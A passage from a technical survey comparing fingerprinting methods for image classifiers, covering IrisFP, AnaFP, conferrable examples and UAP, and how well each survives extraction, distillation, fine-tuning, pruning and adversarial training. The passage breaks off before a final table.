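The limits are still useful for choosing the distance. AnaFP separated copies from independent models better than variants that set $\tau$ to one of the limits without checking the other. It also did better than a variant that gave every input the same difference in probability between the top two labels, which suggests that the best distance varies from input to input.

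### Inputs near the meeting of all class boundaries

Geng and colleagues place an input near the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet, instead of moving it further from one boundary. Close to a single boundary, two labels have similar probabilities, and a small shift can change which is higher. Near the meeting point, the source model can give one label a slightly higher probability and divide the rest equally among the others. Geng and colleagues argue that this widens the gap between the top two labels without pushing the input deep into the top label's region, where independent models would also give that label.

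Their method, IrisFP, chooses a random target label $\hat{y}$ for each picture and sets the probabilities that the source model should return. With $C$ classes and a bias $b$, these are

$$p(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{C} + b, \qquad p(y) = \frac{1 - (1/C + b)}{C - 1} \ \text{ for every other label } y$$

For CIFAR-10, $C = 10$ and $b = 0.2$, so the target label gets a probability of 0.30 and each of the other nine gets about 0.078. IrisFP adjusts the picture to bring the source model's output close to this distribution while penalizing the total change to the pixels. The penalty discourages large perturbations but does not set a maximum.

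The reasoning behind AnaFP's lower limit gives a rough measure of how much alteration such an input can withstand. Probabilities of 0.30 for the target label and 0.078 for each of the other nine correspond to a lead of about 1.35 in the class scores, so the predicted label stays the same as long as no score changes by more than about 0.67. After a larger change, any of the other nine could overtake the target label, since they all trail by the same amount.

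The bias requires the same trade-off as the perturbation bound. Geng and colleagues found that a small value makes the inputs too sensitive to shifts in the boundary, and a large one makes independent models more likely to match them. They chose the bias by experiment, using 0.2 for datasets with ten classes, 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

IrisFP then expands each input into a group of almost identical pictures. A small extra perturbation moves each new picture towards its own target label, also chosen at random. A fingerprint consists of 40 groups of five pictures, or 200 queries. A copy should reproduce many of the labels within a group. An independent model is more likely to give all five pictures the same label, since they look nearly the same, so if the five recorded labels are all different, it can match only one of them. With the same 200 queries,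 40 groups of five worked better than fewer, larger groups or 100 pairs.

Not every group separates copies from independent models equally well, so IrisFP makes more groups than it needs and tests them on nine derived and nine independent models. For each group it calculates the match rate of every model, then ranks the groups by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of numbers:

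$$d = \frac{\mu_D - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_I^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_I$ are the average match rates of the derived and independent models, and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_I$ are their standard deviations. Suppose that derived models match 0.8 of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and independent models match 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $d$ is 0.5/0.127, or about 3.9. A group with averages of 0.9 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.25 scores 1.6, even though derived models match it more often. IrisFP keeps the groups with the highest $d$.

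Each group that remains gets its own threshold, which is an average of the two means weighted by the inverse of their standard deviations:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu_D/\sigma_D + \mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_D + 1/\sigma_I}$$

This puts the threshold the same number of standard deviations from both averages. In the example, the threshold is 0.5, two standard deviations below the derived models' average and two above the independent models', so a suspect has to match at least three of the five pictures for the group to count as matched. If either standard deviation is zero, IrisFP uses the midpoint between the averages. The suspect's final score is the share of groups it matches.

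The method seems to work mainly because of how it selects inputs, groups them and sets thresholds, rather than because it places inputs near the meeting point. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone had an AUC of 0.691, hardly better than the 0.675 that Geng and colleagues measured for IPGuard's points near a single boundary. Selecting the best seeds raised the AUC to 0.748, selected groups with one common threshold reached 0.812, and separate thresholds raised it to 0.893.

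The position of the inputs may also make them easier to detect. Geng and colleagues support their claim of stealth with sample pictures whose changes are hard to see, but a copier can also look at the model's output. An ordinary CIFAR-10 picture usually gets a probability close to 1 for one label, whereas an IrisFP input gets about 0.30 for one label and nearly equal values for the other nine. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tested a related technique for checking whether a hosting company has tampered with a model. They recognised inputs near the meeting of several class boundaries almost perfectly from the model's outputs and internal values, so a small perturbation alone does not hide a query.

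## Survival under model extraction and distillation

An extracted copy can inherit a fingerprint only through the source model's answers. The papers that introduced conferrable examples and the UAP fingerprint both reported near-perfect recognition of extracted copies. In two tests from 2026, the UAP method recognised distilled copies only moderately well, and on some datasets no better than guessing. The tests differ in how the researchers made the copies, in which independent models they used, and probably in how they ran the UAP method.

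### Conferrable examples on retrained copies

Lukas and colleagues compared conferrable examples with IPGuard, which uses points close to the source model's decision boundary. They tested both on ten CIFAR-10 models from outside the ensemble. The derived models were copies retrained on the source model's labels. With 100 inputs in each fingerprint, conferrable examples reached an AUC of 1.0 and IPGuard reached 0.63.

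It is unclear from the description whether there were ten models of each kind or ten in all, but the sample is small either way. If one in ten retrained copies scored as low as an independent model, a sample of ten copies would contain none of these low-scoring copies about 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

Lukas and colleagues also tried to remove the fingerprint with three extraction methods from earlier work:

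- High-fidelity extraction trains the copy on softened probabilities, which give more weight to the less likely classes.
- Iterative extraction starts from a small set of pictures. After each round it perturbs them using the unfinished copy, and the source model labels the results.
- Knockoff extraction queries the source model with pictures from a different domain.

An attack counted as successful if the copy's match rate fell below the decision threshold while its test accuracy stayed at or above 85.55 percent. None of the three methods succeeded on CIFAR-10. The Knockoff copies averaged only 84.55 percent accuracy, so they would have failed whatever their match rate. The fingerprint also survived when the copier could see only the source model's top label.

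Changing the architecture did not remove the fingerprint either. All 36 models in the CIFAR-10 ensemble were ResNet20s, but copies built as DenseNet, VGG16 and VGG19 networks still matched the fingerprint often enough to be detected. These copies averaged between 90.05 and 90.91 percent accuracy, slightly above the source model's 89.30 percent.

On the 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation bound of 0.15, the match rates for retrained copies and independent models were as follows:

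| Architecture | Retrained copy (%) | Independent model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| ResNet56 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
| DenseNet | 90 | 47 | 43 |
| VGG19 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| MobileNetV2 | 97 | 61 | 36 |

Copies made with the other three extraction methods matched between 90 and 98 percent. Every copy scored above every independent model, so any threshold between 61 and 76 percent would classify them all correctly.

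That range is much narrower than the gaps within each architecture, because architecture affects both columns. VGG19 networks had the lowest match rate among both copies and independent models, and the independent MobileNetV2 came within 15 points of the VGG19 copy. An owner who knew the suspect's architecture could set a separate threshold for it, but in practice the owner has only the suspect's answers. The ensemble for this dataset contained several of the tested architectures, so the results provide little evidence about designs that the owner didn't anticipate.

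### Pretrained networks and correct labels

One kind of extraction, transfer learning, did remove the fingerprint. The copier starts from a network already trained for another task and adapts it to the new one. Lukas and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet32, a collection of shrunken ImageNet pictures, and trained it further on the source model's labels for CIFAR-10 pictures. The copies averaged 89.59 percent accuracy, about the same as the source model, but matched too little of the fingerprint to be detected.

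Lukas and colleagues suggest that a copy trained from a pretrained network receives too few updates to pick up the source model's mistakes. The pretrained network passed 80 percent accuracy after one pass through the CIFAR-10 images. It already had useful features, so training on the source model's labels mainly connected those features to the ten classes.

The fingerprint survived when the copier adapted the same pretrained network with pictures from CINIC instead of CIFAR-10. The source model had trained on CIFAR-10, so it probably labelled most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, which would leave few mistakes for a copy to learn. CINIC adds ImageNet pictures that the source model had not seen. The source model would mislabel more of these, and the copy would learn the wrong labels. This would also explain why ordinary copies extracted with CINIC matched the fingerprint slightly more often than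 those extracted with CIFAR-10, even though the CINIC copies were about two percentage points less accurate.

Transfer learning is a serious gap in the protection, since starting from a pretrained network is common practice and reduces the computation a copier needs. The successful attack requires images from the owner's dataset, or perhaps from a very similar one. These are easy to get if the dataset is public, like CIFAR-10, but could be hard to get if it is a private collection of medical scans.

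A copier can also dilute the source model's mistakes with correct labels. Lukas and colleagues gave copiers correct labels for between 50 and 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 pictures and used the source model's answers for the rest. The fingerprint survived at 50 percent, but not reliably above that. Accuracy stayed between 89.1 and 89.6 percent throughout, so the only drawback for the copier is the labelling. For CIFAR-10, 60 percent of the training set is 30,000 pictures, and someone who can label that many has less reason to copy a model.

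### Universal perturbations on extracted copies

Peng and colleagues tested their UAP fingerprint on more models. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they made ten extracted copies and ten independent models in each of four architectures. For FashionMNIST they also varied the optimiser, which brought the total to 240 models besides the source model. They tested the fingerprint on all of these except the ten per dataset they used to train the encoder.

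The table gives the range of average similarity to the source model across architectures, together with the AUC for the UAP method and for IPGuard:

| Dataset | Similarity, copies | Similarity, independent models | AUC, UAP | AUC, IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.11 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05–0.30 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.73–0.82 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

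For one FashionMNIST design, the independent models' similarity scores averaged 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Scores would spread this widely if about one in ten were close to 1 and the others close to 0, so an independent model may occasionally score like a copy. This is a reason to average over several fingerprints, as Peng and colleagues do.

They attribute the smaller gap on TinyImageNet to poorer extraction. The source model classified 47.7 percent of test images correctly, while the copies averaged between 35 and 44 percent, depending on the architecture. The GoogLeNet copies were the least accurate and also had the lowest average similarity.

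A copier might stop training early, accepting a worse model to avoid detection. To test this, Peng and colleagues varied the number of queries and training rounds and grouped the copies by recovery rate, the share of the source model's performance that a copy regains. Similarity rose with the recovery rate, but even copies with a rate of 78 percent had a similarity of 0.88, which was high enough to detect them. This fits their view that a copy reproduces the general shape of the source model's boundary first and the local details later.

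### Extraction in shared benchmarks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each research group builds its own copies and independent models. *Queries, Representation & Detection* tests several fingerprinting methods on two existing collections of models. ModelReuse contains classifiers of flowers and dog breeds, and SACBench is the CIFAR-10 collection that Guan and colleagues built for their own method. The comparison includes IPGuard but not conferrable examples or the UAP method.

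The measure is the share of copies a method detects when its threshold wrongly flags at most 5 percent of independent models. A method that guessed would detect about 5 percent. With 100 queries, all the methods recognised every unaltered copy and every fine-tuned one. Extracted copies were much harder to detect:

| Method | Extracted from probabilities (%) | Extracted from labels (%) | Extracted from labels with adversarial examples (%) |
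|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary pictures | 46 | 7 | 6 |
| IPGuard | 64 | 12 | 2 |
| Anna Karenina Heuristic | 78 | 46 | 92 |
| Guan and colleagues' method | 81 | 59 | 100 |

The Anna Karenina Heuristic (the paper's own baseline) and the method of Guan and colleagues both start from the source model's natural errors. They detected several times as many copies extracted from labels as IPGuard did, and they still detected more when the copier used adversarial examples during extraction.

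The paper also proves how well the heuristic can clear an independent model. Let $\alpha$ be the source model's accuracy, $\alpha'$ the independent model's accuracy, and $\delta$ the share of all pictures on which the two give different labels. If they disagree on a picture that the source model gets right, the independent model must be wrong, which happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of pictures. All other disagreements fall on the source model's errors, which make up $1-\alpha$ of pictures. The share of these errors on which the two models disagree, $\delta_C$, is therefore at least

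$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose the source model is 90 percent accurate, the independent model is 92 percent accurate, and they disagree on 12 percent of pictures. Then $\delta_C$ is at least $(0.12-0.08)/0.10 = 0.4$, so the models disagree on at least 40 percent of the pictures that the source model gets wrong, compared with 12 percent of all pictures. The proof covers detection only of exact copies, which repeat every error. The number of errors that an extracted copy repeats has to be measured by experiment.

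The paper mainly criticises the benchmarks. Most of their tasks involve copies that almost any method can recognise, so a method's average score over a whole benchmark is weak evidence of how well it detects extracted models. The copies and independent models may also be too easy to tell apart. In SACBench, independent models disagreed with the source model on its errors much more often than copies did, with little overlap between the two groups, whereas in ModelReuse the groups overlapped considerably. The models in SACBench also varied less, which may have inflated the results of methods tested on it. The clear separation between its copies and independent models on natural errors particularly suits the method that Guan and colleagues introduced with the benchmark.

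The source model's natural errors can also improve an adversarial fingerprint. IPGuard's detection rate on ModelReuse rose by about 10 percentage points when its search started from images that the source model already misclassified.

### The 2026 tests

Two later papers used larger and more varied collections. In the test of AnaFP, Yang and colleagues made 20 derived models with each of six kinds of alteration and compared them with 120 independent models. One of the six was distillation, in which a new network of the same or a different architecture learned to reproduce the source model's probabilities. They also made a separate set of copies by pruning the source model before distilling it. The AUCs on these copies were low for every method, including their own:

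| Method | CIFAR-10, distilled | CIFAR-10, pruned then distilled | CIFAR-100, distilled | MNIST, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
| UAP | 0.679 | 0.625 | 0.598 | 0.635 |
| Anna Karenina Heuristic | 0.616 | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.765 |
| IPGuard | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.535 |

MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues tested three more methods, but none beat the best result in any of these columns. On CIFAR-100, the best method did little better than guessing.

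In reported tests on distilled CIFAR-10 copies, AnaFP detected 80 percent of the copies and wrongly flagged 22 percent of independent models, or about 26 out of 120. The UAP method detected 73 percent of the copies and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the independent models. These error rates are too high to support an accusation of copying.

The UAP method's overall AUC on CIFAR-10 was much higher, at 0.850, but only 20 of the 120 derived models were distilled. The other 100 started from the source model's weights, and the method recognised most kinds of these more easily. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflects performance on models that were not distilled, a problem with averages that *Queries, Representation & Detection* points out.

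Geng and colleagues used the same numbers of models to test IrisFP, but with more datasets and source models. Their AUCs for distilled copies varied widely:

| Dataset | UAP, ResNet-18 source | Anna Karenina, ResNet-18 source | UAP, MobileNet-V2 source | Anna Karenina, MobileNet-V2 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.526 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.709 | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
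| FashionMNIST | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.658 | 0.821 |
| MNIST | 0.455 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.569 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.799 | 0.820 |

IrisFP did considerably better on some of these datasets. With a ResNet-18 source model, its AUC for distilled copies was 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 on FashionMNIST. It also had the highest AUC of the five methods on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly behind the best baseline, which was the Anna Karenina Heuristic when the source model was MobileNet-V2.

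The heuristic beat the UAP method in seven of the ten comparisons in the table, but neither was reliable. On Tiny-ImageNet, both scored about 0.8 when the source model was a MobileNet-V2 but below 0.5 when it was a ResNet-18. A score below 0.5 means that the independent models tended to match the fingerprint more often than the distilled copies did. An owner who tested a fingerprint on one architecture could not assume it would work on another.

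### IPGuard as a yardstick

Several of these papers include IPGuard as a baseline, which gives a rough way to compare the difficulty of their tests. All the results below are AUCs for CIFAR-10 copies made by extraction or distillation:

| Test | IPGuard | Other method |
|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues, retrained copies | 0.63 | Conferrable examples, 1.0 |
| Peng and colleagues, extracted copies | 0.75 | UAP, 1.0 |
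| Guan and colleagues, copies extracted from labels | 0.81 | Conferrable examples, 0.83 |
| Yang and colleagues, distilled copies | 0.56 | UAP, 0.68 |

IPGuard's AUC ranges from 0.56 to 0.81 on nominally the same task. Some of this variation may come from how each group implemented IPGuard, but the test by Yang and colleagues was probably harder than the one by Peng and colleagues. IPGuard's AUC was 0.19 lower on the test by Yang and colleagues, and the UAP method's was 0.32 lower. A harder test could therefore explain much of the UAP method's decline, though perhaps not all of it.

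In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, IPGuard did better than it had for Lukas and colleagues, but conferrable examples did worse. A harder test would normally have lowered both, so the cause may lie in how Guan and colleagues generated the conferrable examples or in how their copies differed from those in the ensemble. On copies extracted from full probabilities, the conferrable examples scored 0.90, which was closer to the original result. This retest used the collection that Guan and colleagues built for their own competing method, so it isn't neutral either. Neither of the 2026 tests includes conferrable examples.

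In all four tests, the researchers' own method performed best. A research group usually has more reason to tune its own method than the baselines, and this alone would make a method look worse in later papers than in the one that introduced it.

### The missing encoder

The UAP method's extra loss may come from the way later researchers ran it. In their appendices, Yang and colleagues give detailed settings for AnaFP but do not mention an encoder for the UAP baseline. Geng and colleagues describe the encoder when they review earlier work, but they don't say whether they trained one.

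Geng and colleagues also allow each method only 200 queries, enough for one of the 20 fingerprints that Peng and colleagues recommend. Even with an encoder, the baseline would have had far less evidence than in the original tests.

UAPs also fool many independent models, so counting matching labels without an encoder would do a poor job of distinguishing copies from independent models. The 2026 figures may therefore understate the full method's performance. Testing this would require running the original method, with its encoder, on the newer collections of models.

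The baseline based on natural errors has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues correctly describe the original heuristic as leaving the misclassified pictures unaltered, while Geng and colleagues describe it as making adversarial examples from them. On distilled CIFAR-100 copies of a ResNet-18, the heuristic's AUC was 0.592 in the first test and 0.858 in the second. The two teams share several members and describe the same distillation procedure, so the difference may come from the baseline, the choice of independent models, or both.

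### What the copies learned from

The copies also differed in how much they could learn about the source model's mistakes. Peng and colleagues used an extraction attack called CloudLeak, which trains the copy on the source model's answers to both ordinary pictures and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary, where the source model is often wrong. A copy trained on those answers learns the errors directly, so a fingerprint made from adversarial perturbations should be easier to find in it.

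Distillation in the 2026 tests may have passed on much less. Both groups trained their ResNet-18 source models for 600 epochs, long enough for such a network to classify nearly all its training pictures correctly and with high confidence. They then distilled the models at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures raise the small probabilities, so the copy learns more about which wrong classes the source model assigns more probability. Neither group specifies which pictures it used for distillation. If they were the source model's own training pictures, the copy's training targets would have been something like 0.999 for the correct class and almost 0 for the others. An independent model trained on the correct labels has nearly the same targets, so the two models would end up much alike.

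Copies made in this way are a fair test, since a copier may well have the owner's training pictures, but they are a different test from CloudLeak. A copier without those pictures has to query the source model with others, on which the source model makes more mistakes. The CINIC results of Lukas and colleagues suggest that this makes the copy easier to recognise.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Lukas and colleagues also retrained their copies on the source model's training pictures and still reached an AUC of 1.0. Their source model was a ResNet20, a far smaller network than a ResNet-18, and it probably fitted its training pictures less closely. More importantly, they retrained the 18 derived models in their ensemble in the same way as the test copies, so the search had already rejected any input that did not survive this procedure.

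### Preparing for the right kind of copy

A fingerprint seems to work best when the owner prepares it on the same kind of copy it is later tested on. Peng and colleagues trained their encoder on five copies made with the same extraction attack as the test copies. IrisFP keeps only the groups of inputs that work on a sample of derived models, a third of which are distilled. AnaFP also has distilled models in its pool, but they don't affect the direction of each perturbation, so they can't guide the search towards mistakes that distillation passes on.

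On distilled CIFAR-100 copies of a ResNet-18, IrisFP reached 0.927 and AnaFP 0.596. These scores come from different tests, and the UAP method and the Anna Karenina Heuristic also scored higher in the IrisFP test, so the methods explain only part of the difference. The difference is still consistent with the idea that selecting inputs on distilled copies helps. Conferrable examples might therefore do better than the UAP baseline in the 2026 tests if the owner's ensemble included similarly distilled copies.

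IPGuard, the UAP baseline and the Anna Karenina Heuristic had no such preparation, unless the UAP baseline did include an encoder. This makes the comparison uneven, but it also reflects a real difference between the methods. With extra computation, an owner can train some distilled models in advance, but can't know which pictures, architecture or pretrained network a copier will choose.

### The variety of independent models

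A fingerprint can also score worse because the independent models are harder to tell from copies. An independent model with the same architecture and training data as the source model is the most likely to share its mistakes. Peng and colleagues used four architectures for their independent models on CIFAR-10 and left out the source model's own. Geng and colleagues used six architectures and Yang and colleagues used ten, and both included the source model's architecture in their ResNet-18 tests.

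Peng and colleagues also varied the training data, using half of the available images for the source model and another sample of the same size, which overlapped with the first, for each independent model. The overlap made no difference on FashionMNIST, but they did not test an independent model with both the same training data and the same architecture as the source model.

Adding models of new kinds can lower the AUC. Adding more of the same kinds would not lower it on average, though it would make a perfect score by luck less likely. In the ImageNet test of Lukas and colleagues, the independent models' match rates ranged from 34 to 61 percent across only five architectures. If a model with a sixth architecture had matched 80 percent, it would have scored above the VGG19 copy, and the fingerprint would not have separated copies from independent models perfectly.

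## Survival under fine-tuning, pruning and adversarial training

A copy made by altering the source model's weights starts with all of the source's mistakes and can only lose some of them, whereas a freshly trained copy has to learn them. Fingerprints therefore usually survive changes to the weights better than they survive extraction. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, for example, the UAP method had an AUC of 0.868 on fine-tuned copies and 0.679 on distilled ones. Adversarial training is the main exception, because it acts directly on the kind of mistake these fingerprints use.

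### How each alteration moves the decision boundary

Fine-tuning usually takes smaller steps than the original training. The source model already classifies most of its training images correctly, so if the copier fine-tunes on similar images, the loss is low and the updates are small. The fingerprint inputs are not among these images, so the loss does not penalize the model's mistakes on them. Their predicted labels change only if an update made for other images happens to move the decision boundary past them.

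Light pruning removes weights that contribute little to the class scores, so it shifts the decision boundary only slightly. Heavy pruning also removes important weights, which shifts the boundary near ordinary images too and lowers accuracy.

Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the copier stores them as 8-bit integers, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.004.

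A fingerprint input keeps its recorded label after fine-tuning, pruning or adversarial training if the class scores shift little compared with that label's lead over the others, which is also the reasoning behind AnaFP's lower limit. A copier who wants to keep the model accurate can't change the scores on ordinary pictures much, and fingerprint inputs lie close to ordinary pictures.

Adversarial training changes the boundary in exactly the places where fingerprint inputs lie. Guan and colleagues write the copier's objective as

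$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, M(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the copy with weights $\theta$ and $M$ is the source model. For each picture $x_i$, the inner step finds the perturbation that raises the copy's loss the most. The outer step then trains the copy to give the perturbed picture the label that the source model gives the original. The copier needs no correct labels for this, only the source model's answers.

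If adversarial training succeeded completely, the copy would give everything within $\epsilon$ of a training picture the same label as that picture. A conferrable example relies on the opposite, because it lies close to an ordinary picture but has a different label.

### Conferrable examples after fine-tuning and pruning

Lukas and colleagues tested four kinds of fine-tuning. Two of them update either one layer near the output or the whole network. The other two do the same after replacing that layer's weights with random ones. The match rates below are for the 100 ImageNet classes, with a perturbation bound of 0.15:

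| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 89.30 | 55.70 | – |
| One layer updated | 89.59 | 57.30 | 100 |
| All layers updated | 89.57 | 61.30 | 100 |
| One layer reset, only that layer updated | 87.90 | 59.00 | 100 |
| One layer reset, all layers updated | 87.25 | 45.00 | 82 |

Updating all layers without a reset raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and removed no matches. Someone who steals a model can therefore improve it considerably and still leave the whole fingerprint in place.

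The only variant that lost matches also lost 10.7 points of accuracy. Its match rate was 82 percent, still well above the 61 percent of the highest-scoring independent model. But four of the five architectures that Lukas and colleagues retrained from scratch on the source model's labels matched at least 90 percent. A copy that starts from the source model's weights can therefore have a lower match rate than a model retrained from scratch, if the copier changes those weights enough.

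On CIFAR-10, the fingerprint also survived all four kinds of fine-tuning. For pruning, Lukas and colleagues removed 70, 80 or 90 percent of the weights in stages. The match rate fell as they removed more weights, and accuracy fell to 88.00, 86.97 and 83.36 percent respectively. The fingerprint survived pruning at 70 and 80 percent. Pruning at 90 percent failed as an attack because it took accuracy below their limit of 85.55 percent.

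The result for the 90 percent rate depends on the limit set for accuracy loss. A copier who accepted a loss of six points instead of just under four would consider that model usable. Other ways of weakening the fingerprint reduce accuracy more. Lukas and colleagues also trained copies with differential privacy, which adds noise to the updates to limit how much a model learns from any single picture, and those copies reached only about 76 percent accuracy.

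### Universal perturbations after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation

Peng and colleagues altered the weights of copies extracted from their FashionMNIST model. They fine-tuned the copies for ten iterations on test images, pruned them at rates between 0.2 and 0.6, or converted their weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. Every altered copy kept a similarity above 0.88 to the source model, while the averages for independent models on this dataset were at most 0.11. Peng and colleagues suggest that these changes hardly affect the decision boundary.

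The changes were mild, though. The highest pruning rate was below the lowest that Lukas and colleagues used, and ten iterations of fine-tuning leave little time for the decision boundary to move.

Research on compression suggests that UAPs carry over less well. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) made UAPs for full, pruned and quantised ResNet-18 networks and tested each one on the others. They found only limited transfer between pruned and full models, and concluded that the two have different weaknesses. The effect was clearest for soft filter pruning, which repeatedly sets the least important filters to zero during training and lets them recover in the next round.

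This is only partly a problem for fingerprinting. A network trained from scratch with soft filter pruning on correct labels is an independent model, so the source model's UAP ideally shouldn't transfer to it. Pruning a finished network is closer to what a copier would do. Matachana and colleagues also counted how often a UAP caused any error, whereas Peng and colleagues compare the whole pattern of responses, which may survive even when the UAP causes fewer errors. The results differed between CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, so a result on one dataset may not hold on another. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) summarises similar findings for ordinary adversarial examples, whose transfer between compressed and uncompressed versions of a model depends on the model, the compression method and the attack.

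The 2026 tests altered the source model's own weights, and some of the changes were much larger. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 copies for 200 epochs. They also pruned copies at rates from 10 to 90 percent without any retraining, and combined fine-tuning with pruning or with random noise added to the weights. The AUCs were:

| Method | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Noise, then fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
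|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
| UAP | 1.000 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Anna Karenina Heuristic | 0.999 | 0.848 | 0.716 | 0.701 |
| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.671 |

Pruning alone barely affected any method. Fine-tuning seems to have caused nearly all the damage to the UAP method, since adding noise or pruning first made no real difference. The combined changes weakened the heuristic based on natural errors much more than fine-tuning alone did.

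An AUC of 0.868 means a fine-tuned copy scores below a randomly chosen independent model about 13 percent of the time. This is a large drop from the clear separation Peng and colleagues found. The longer fine-tuning probably explains part of the drop, and the baseline may also have lacked the encoder.

Fingerprints sometimes survive fine-tuning better than pruning. When Geng and colleagues tested the UAP method on copies of a ResNet-18, its AUC on MNIST was 0.966 for fine-tuned copies but only 0.630 for pruned ones. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.809 for fine-tuned copies and 0.998 for pruned ones. Neither of the 2026 papers reports the accuracy of the altered copies. Some copies, especially those that lost 90 percent of their weights without retraining, may have been too inaccurate to use.

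### Removing a fingerprint by adversarial training

Lukas and colleagues used adversarial training to train new networks on the source model's labels, generating the perturbed images with projected gradient descent. At a perturbation bound of 0.025, these copies matched 15 percent of the fingerprint on average, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing and the decision threshold of 75 percent. Lukas and colleagues call this the most effective removal attack they tried.

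The copies had an average accuracy of 89.75 percent, slightly higher than the source model's 89.30 percent. But if the attack takes ten steps for every training update, each update requires about eleven times as many passes through the network as in ordinary training. Lukas and colleagues assume that the copier has unlimited computing power, so the extra computation would not be an obstacle.

A copier may not need to use adversarial training from the start. Guan and colleagues first extracted a copy in the usual way and then trained it adversarially, which they say can evade detection after only a few epochs.

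Peng and colleagues found a trade-off more favourable to the owner. They trained their FashionMNIST copies further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, adding 128 in each iteration. For the first 120 iterations, the similarity to the source model stayed near 0.99. It then fell to 0.89, which they still consider high. They report that after 270 iterations the gap between copies and independent models was imperceptible, but the copies' utility had dropped by 0.17. If utility means accuracy, a copy that started at 88 percent would end at about 71 percent.

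Peng and colleagues conclude that a copier has to choose between a useful model and an undetected one. The result of Lukas and colleagues shows that not every copier faces this choice. The two tests differ in dataset, fingerprint and training procedure, so the loss of 0.17 may come from the way Peng and colleagues ran the adversarial training. Another copier might remove the same fingerprint with a smaller loss of accuracy, for example by mixing in more ordinary pictures. An owner can't rely on this loss for protection without testing the strongest adversarial training a copier could use.

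### When copies match less often than independent models

The two 2026 tests gave different results for how well the UAP method survives adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.783 in the test by Yang and colleagues and 0.346 in the test by Geng and colleagues. An AUC of 0.346 means that a randomly chosen copy outscores a randomly chosen independent model only about 35 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

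The score is this low because adversarially trained copies match less of the fingerprint than independent models do. Adversarial training makes a copy resistant to perturbations in general, including those in the fingerprint, so it gives many of the inputs their correct label. Ordinary independent models lack this resistance, and some of the perturbations that fool the source model also fool them. In the test by Lukas and colleagues, independent models matched more than 50 percent of the conferrable fingerprint, compared with 15 percent for the adversarially trained copies. Any threshold low enough to catch the average copy would also flag nearly every independent model.

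The most extreme case is ADV-TRA, which queries a model with a series of inputs along a path that crosses several decision boundaries. In the test by Geng and colleagues, it recognised every fine-tuned and every pruned copy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but its AUC on adversarially trained copies was 0.025, meaning that almost every one of those copies scored below almost every independent model.

Accusing the models with the lowest scores instead wouldn't help. It would clear all the ordinary copies, which score high, and accuse any independent developer who had used adversarial training to make a model more secure. A low score is evidence that a model resists adversarial examples, whether or not it was copied.

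The difference between 0.783 and 0.346 is too large to be chance, because each test's results varied by only a few hundredths between runs. Yang and colleagues continued training from the source model's weights on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, and Geng and colleagues describe much the same procedure. Neither group states how large the perturbations were. Geng and colleagues also measured lower AUCs for IPGuard, ADV-TRA and the Anna Karenina Heuristic on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies, but the two groups measured similar AUCs for the UAP method on fine-tuned copies. The most likely explanation is that Geng and colleagues used stronger adversarial training, with larger perturbations or more epochs.

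### Preparing a fingerprint for adversarially trained copies

Lukas and colleagues propose using adversarial training when the owner generates conferrable examples, but they did not test this. The simplest version would include adversarially trained copies among the 18 derived models in the ensemble. The search would then have to find perturbations that make those copies predict the wrong label too, and the filter would reject any input that did not fool them.

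Inputs that fool adversarially trained copies but not independent networks may be hard to find. Adversarial training stops a copy from relying on many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use. A mistake that survives would have to depend on more robust features, which independent networks are more likely to share, or on a larger perturbation, which also tends to fool independent networks. Adding adversarially trained copies to the ensemble could therefore raise the match rate for independent networks as well as for copies.

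IrisFP is the nearest thing to a test of the proposal. Geng and colleagues include three adversarially trained copies among the nine derived models that they use to select groups of inputs and set thresholds. Their AUCs on other adversarially trained copies were:

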